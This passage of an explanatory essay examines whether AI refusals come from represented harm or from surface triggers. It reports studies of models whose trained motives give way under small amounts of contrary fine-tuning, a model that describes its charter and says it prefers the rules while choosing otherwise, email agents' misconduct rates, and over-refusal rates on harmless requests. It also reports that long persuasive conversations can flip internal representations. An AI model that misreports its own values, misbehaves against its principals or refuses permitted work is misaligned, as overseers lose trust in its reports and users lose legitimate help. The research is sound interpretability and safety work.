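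Baines and colleagues also tested whether a trained motive persists when some of the training examples contradict it. In the trading world, some models trained on documents about the charter and others on documents about an AI that maximizes profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. Where the motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximized profit 92% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favored the opposite motive, the first group followed the charter only 13% of the time and the second maximized profit 46% of the time.

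The documents may still have taught something deep. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they carried no information about which one was right, and all the evidence that did bear on the question favored profit. A new clerk whose handbook praised fairness would sensibly decide that the handbook was for show after seeing the cheapest crew chosen every time fairness and profit conflicted.

That defense doesn't work for the email agents. When the researchers reversed 2% of the fine-tuning examples, misconduct in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, even though the other 98% still showed good conduct. With 20% reversed, it reached 67%, the rate before any of this training. The documents did give some protection, since a copy without them misbehaved 65% of the time with only 2% reversed. Qwen3 was much more resistant than Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues had reported more resistance, but their model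 started that comparison with a misconduct rate of about 50%, which left it less room to get worse.

After the charter model switched to pursuing profit, it could still explain the charter in ordinary conversation, and it claimed to prefer following the rules about as often as the version that did follow them. In another variant, reinforcement learning on the ambiguous tasks produced a model that often used the charter in its written reasoning to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the documents, and then picked the cheapest. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, asking this model about its values would give a misleading answer.

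The charter still had some influence, though. When the researchers varied how much more the crew the charter favored cost, the model that had seen only ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew at every price. The model that had seen 164 examples of profit-seeking chose it less often as the price rose. A large enough saving could now outweigh the charter, much as a good enough reason could persuade an assistant to stop protecting the pensioner.

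## What the inside of the network can show

The trading model explained its charter well and then chose the cheapest crew, which is a good reason to look for evidence inside a network as well as in its replies. That evidence also bears on an objection to the distinction between deep values and shallow triggers. A network computes its output from its input, so something in the input sets off every response. If the word "trick" sets off one refusal and a description of the pensioner's losses sets off another, a critic can say that both are triggers and that the term excludes nothing.

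The critic is right that every response starts with an input, but this is also true of people, as when the father at the hot stove moved because of what he saw. Responses can differ in what happens between the input and the output. A response is reason-mediated to the extent that the input affects it through an internal representation of the reason, such as the harm that would probably follow, rather than by a route from surface features that bypasses this representation. A representation here is a pattern of activity in the network that varies with some feature of the situation and that later computation can use.

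Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, ask the same question about refusals. A model might refuse because of an underlying concept of toxicity, or because of something that tends to accompany it, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. They expect the first kind of refusal to carry over to new cases much more reliably. The definition doesn't mention robustness, so this expectation could turn out to be false.

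### Measuring the route

Researchers can separate such routes with causal mediation analysis, which they used on people before they used it on networks. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied it to language models, gives the example of a drug that affects patients through its standard mechanism and also by changing whether they take aspirin. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how a patient on the drug would do if they took the same amount of aspirin as they would have without it. Researchers have to estimate this for patients, but in a network they can run the computation on one request and overwrite part of its activity with activity recorded from another.

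Let h be the man's first request, which contains the word "trick", and let b be a harmless request for friendly letters to the pensioner about a bank's new opening hours. P(h, m_b) is the probability of refusal when the network receives h but its representation of harm is in the state that b produces. Then

$$\underbrace{P(h,m_h)-P(b,m_b)}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{P(h,m_h)-P(h,m_b)}_{\text{through the representation}}+\underbrace{P(h,m_b)-P(b,m_b)}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

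*Bayesian Sparse Mediation Analysis with Targeted Penalization of Natural Indirect Effects* (2020) gives the general form of the two terms on the right, the natural indirect effect and the natural direct effect. The share of the refusal that the reason mediates is the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect.

Suppose an assistant refuses h 95% of the time and b 5% of the time, a total effect of 90 points. After a researcher swaps in the harmless state, it refuses h 35% of the time. The representation of harm therefore carries 60 of the 90 points, or two thirds of the effect. If a second assistant with the same initial refusal rates still refused h 86% of the time after the swap, its share would be 9/90, or 10%. Without the swap, nobody could distinguish the two assistants by their replies to h and b.

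The researcher can also do the reverse and copy the internal state from the harmful request into the run on the harmless one. The two versions agree if the effects of wording and harm add up, but those effects may interact. The table gives invented refusal rates for four assistants.

| What the assistant responds to | "Trick" wording, harm state | "Trick" wording, harmless state | Friendly wording, harm state | Friendly wording, harmless state | Share, by removing harm | Share, by adding harm |
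|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harm | 95% | 35% | 65% | 5% | 67% | 67% |
| Mostly wording | 95% | 86% | 14% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Either one is enough | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Both are necessary | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The man's second request, for friendly letters about moving her savings, combines friendly wording with harm. The assistant in the last row would write those letters 95% of the time, even though its share by the first measure is 100%. Adding harm is therefore the better test for predicting whether a refusal survives a disguise. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that studies of language models have used both versions under the same name. Both versions also put the network into combinations of states that it might never reach by itself, where it may behave oddly.

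None of this shows that the representation is labeled correctly. If the pattern a researcher calls "harm" became active whenever the word "trick" appeared, the share could be 100% and the assistant would still be reacting to the word rather than the harm. The researcher first has to check that the pattern follows the harm when the wording changes, which requires edited pairs of requests like those in a test of counterfactual robustness.

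### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A single word can make a model refuse more often. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one alarming word, such as "bomb", to requests that had nothing to do with it. On 130 requests that all eight of their models had answered, adding a word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. When asked in a separate chat, one small model could pick out the word that didn't belong in most of the requests they tried, but the word still made it refuse more often. Xue and colleagues found a related pattern in the internal activity of a Llama 2 model, where the harmless requests it refused were closer to cleaned-up versions of its harmful training requests than the ones it answered were.

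Neither result shows how a stray word like "bomb" leads to a refusal. The word might trigger refusal directly, or it might raise the model's estimate of harm, as it would for a person who wondered why the word was there. To tell which, researchers first need to know whether a network represents harm separately from refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. They recorded the models' internal activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens that developers add. They then looked at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activity clustered by whether the request was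 harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. At the last token of the prompt, it clustered by whether the model refused.

They calculated a direction from each grouping by taking the difference between the centers of its two groups. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, so they were nearly unrelated. Adding either direction to the models' activity made them refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each one represented. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harm direction changed the model's judgment of the cake, and its answer became "Certainly". The refusal direction mostly produced the words of a refusal, and the answer to the harm question generally stayed "No".

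The models' judgments of harm were sometimes better than their decisions. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from Qwen2's own harm signal caught 75% of harmful requests that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the purpose.

Other work locates the weak point in the link between detecting harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages were nearly the same in the middle layers, with similarities of about 0.9. The change that produced a refusal came later and had almost nothing in common with them. An assistant that protects the pensioner in English but not in Welsh might therefore detect the harm in both languages but fail to act on it in Welsh. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez,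 Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that eight open models refused less often when they could act through software tools, although the harm was still clearly detectable in their activity. Training can apparently strengthen the link. *HARC* (2026) reports a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together and improves safety without a general loss of ability.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured something close to the share defined above. The study first found directions in the activity that separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. It then used pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite outcomes, such as a plan to embezzle an employer's funds and a plan to handle them honestly. Swapping all the relevant activity between paired requests changed the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral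 judgment. The study measured how much of that change remained when the swap covered only the moral directions.

In OLMo 3, the moral directions reproduced 66% of the effect on judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. In Llama 3.1 the figures were 79% and 85%. So Llama's refusals seem to depend on much the same moral information as its judgments, while OLMo's seem to depend on much less of it. The study found that harm lay largely outside the moral directions, and harm is the reason that matters in the pensioner case, so a low figure isn't necessarily a sign of a reflex. But a single harm direction reproduced only 33% of the effect on refusal in OLMo, so much of the route to refusal is still unidentified. The OLMo figures come from 42 pairs, too few to separate refusal from judgment with confidence, and they describe internal signals rather than actual replies.

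The same study followed OLMo through its training. By the end of pretraining, the moral directions were close to their final form, but the refusal direction had only a weak counterpart (similarity 0.155). This supports the earlier suspicion that a language model's trigger may be a wrong connection to a concept the model already has.

### Information that the network doesn't use

A network can contain information about harm without using it to decide anything. A model that has learned to predict news stories and court reports needs to keep track of who gets hurt, whether or not this affects its refusals. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes the general point that the information a classifier can read out of a network is only an upper bound on what the network could be using. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also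 urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

The gap between what can be read from a network's activity and what can be used to change its answers can be very large. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six sizes of the open model Pythia at eight stages of training. As early as step 1,000 of 143,000, a simple classifier could read the information a task depended on from the models' activity almost perfectly. But pushing the activity along the direction the classifier found made no detectable difference to the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, and made them worse in four others. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports the same gap in a Gemma model, on a task with numerical answers.

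These failures are limited evidence because Xun pushed along only one direction at one place in the network, and the network might use the same information in another form elsewhere. The models also had no safety training, and the tasks weren't moral ones. Still, the results show why a classifier's 99% accuracy at detecting harm is no evidence that harm affects the refusal. Zhao and colleagues' finding is stronger evidence because adding the harm direction changed what the models did.

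### One value and many mechanisms

If a value is a standing disposition to treat harm as a reason, different networks could have the same value with very different mechanisms, just as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch keep time in different ways. Even training networks on the same examples doesn't guarantee the same mechanism.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. The first had the model imitate good replies, the second added written reasoning about why the request was safe or harmful, and the third, preference training, used pairs of better and worse replies. In all three models, imitation and preference training produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after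 imitation and preference training, but built up gradually across the network after training with reasoning.

The researchers also swapped activity between harmful and harmless runs, one component at a time, to find which ones affected refusal. In Llama and Gemma, the components with the most effect changed with the training method. In Qwen, the same kind of component had the most effect under all three methods. The mechanism therefore depended on both the training and the design of the network.

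The methods also differed in how often the models refused requests that only look dangerous, like the one about killing a Python process. The table gives the refusal rates for 250 such requests.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
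| Qwen3 8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Adding reasons to the training reduced mistaken refusals in every model, and in Gemma it almost eliminated them. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure whether a representation of harm mediated the refusals, so this result doesn't establish that the distinct mechanism is the one that weighs reasons. Part of the difference may have a simpler cause, which is that a model that writes out its reasoning first doesn't need to have a refusal ready when its reply begins. The preference training also used a somewhat different set of examples, and when the researchers ran one of the trained models twice, its decisions differed on 7% of the harmless requests.

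Because mechanisms vary, an investigator can't identify a value by finding a particular circuit. The representation is whatever tracks harm and affects the decision. It might be one direction, or the combined effect of many small detectors, like the bag of heuristics that some models use for arithmetic.

This freedom can make the criterion empty. Mueller and colleagues list many kinds of mediator, from a single neuron to the whole output of a layer. In many networks, everything that influences the reply has to pass through each layer, so an investigator who treats a whole layer as the representation of harm will measure a share of 100%, even for a network that only looks for the word "trick". To avoid this, the investigator has to first identify the representation by what it tracks, and then measure how much of the refusal goes through it.

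### Representations that change during a conversation

A direction that tracks harm in short test questions may stop tracking it later in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on the activity of Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of questions with reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as the game required, and its activity for false answers now fell on the "factual" side of the classifier. A direction for ethical answers, found in the same way, also reversed.

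The simplest explanation is that the classifier had never isolated truth. It may have picked up which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers trained a new classifier on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, then tested it after longer conversations. In one, the model discussed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. After that conversation, the classifier's results for general facts mostly held, but its results for answers about chakras reversed, and the model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. Pushing the model's activity along a related direction also had opposite effects before and after the conversation.

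Lampinen and colleagues didn't establish that these representations caused the answers, and they think the model may have been acting out a role. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Plainly fictional stories had much less effect on the representations, and the same conversations also had much less effect in the smallest of three Gemma models.

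In the pensioner's case, then, a share measured on single requests may not hold after an hour of conversation. The man could spend that hour building a story in which he is her devoted son and the letters are a kindness. If the assistant's representation of harm reversed for this one topic, its refusals could be as reason-mediated as before, but it would write the letters because it would now represent refusing as the harmful choice. An investigator would have to repeat the measurement at several points in long conversations, including ones in which somebody tries to change the model's view of a particular person.

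### Representing harm and caring about it

A swindler knows accurately how much a pensioner stands to lose, and he uses that knowledge in every letter he writes. So a representation of harm can control behavior completely without any concern for the victim. Concern also requires that the harm count against the action, as it does when the representation makes an assistant refuse.

Even then, the investigator may have misread what the network represents. After refusal training, a pattern that seems to represent harm might instead represent "the kind of request my makers forbid". A model that tracked only this could still answer Zhao and colleagues' question about the cake correctly. To distinguish the two readings, the investigator could test something harmful but not forbidden, such as an open and lawful offer of an investment that will probably ruin the investor, and a harmless request on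 a forbidden topic. If the supposed harm signal stayed low for the first and rose for the second, "forbidden" would be the better label.

Caring about someone also affects more than whether one refuses to harm them. A bank clerk who cares about the pensioner will refuse to help the swindler, but she will also ask why the money has to move today, call the pensioner, and slow down when something seems wrong. If a network's harm signal affects only whether it refuses or complies, its disposition is much narrower than hers, perhaps too narrow to count as a value, even if the signal mediates every refusal.

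Researchers could test this with existing tools. They could raise the harm signal while an assistant sorts mail, plans a trip or drafts a contract, and see whether it becomes more careful in ways that suit the task, such as checking a recipient or pointing out a risky clause. If it only began to apologize and decline, the representation would be connected to refusal and little else.
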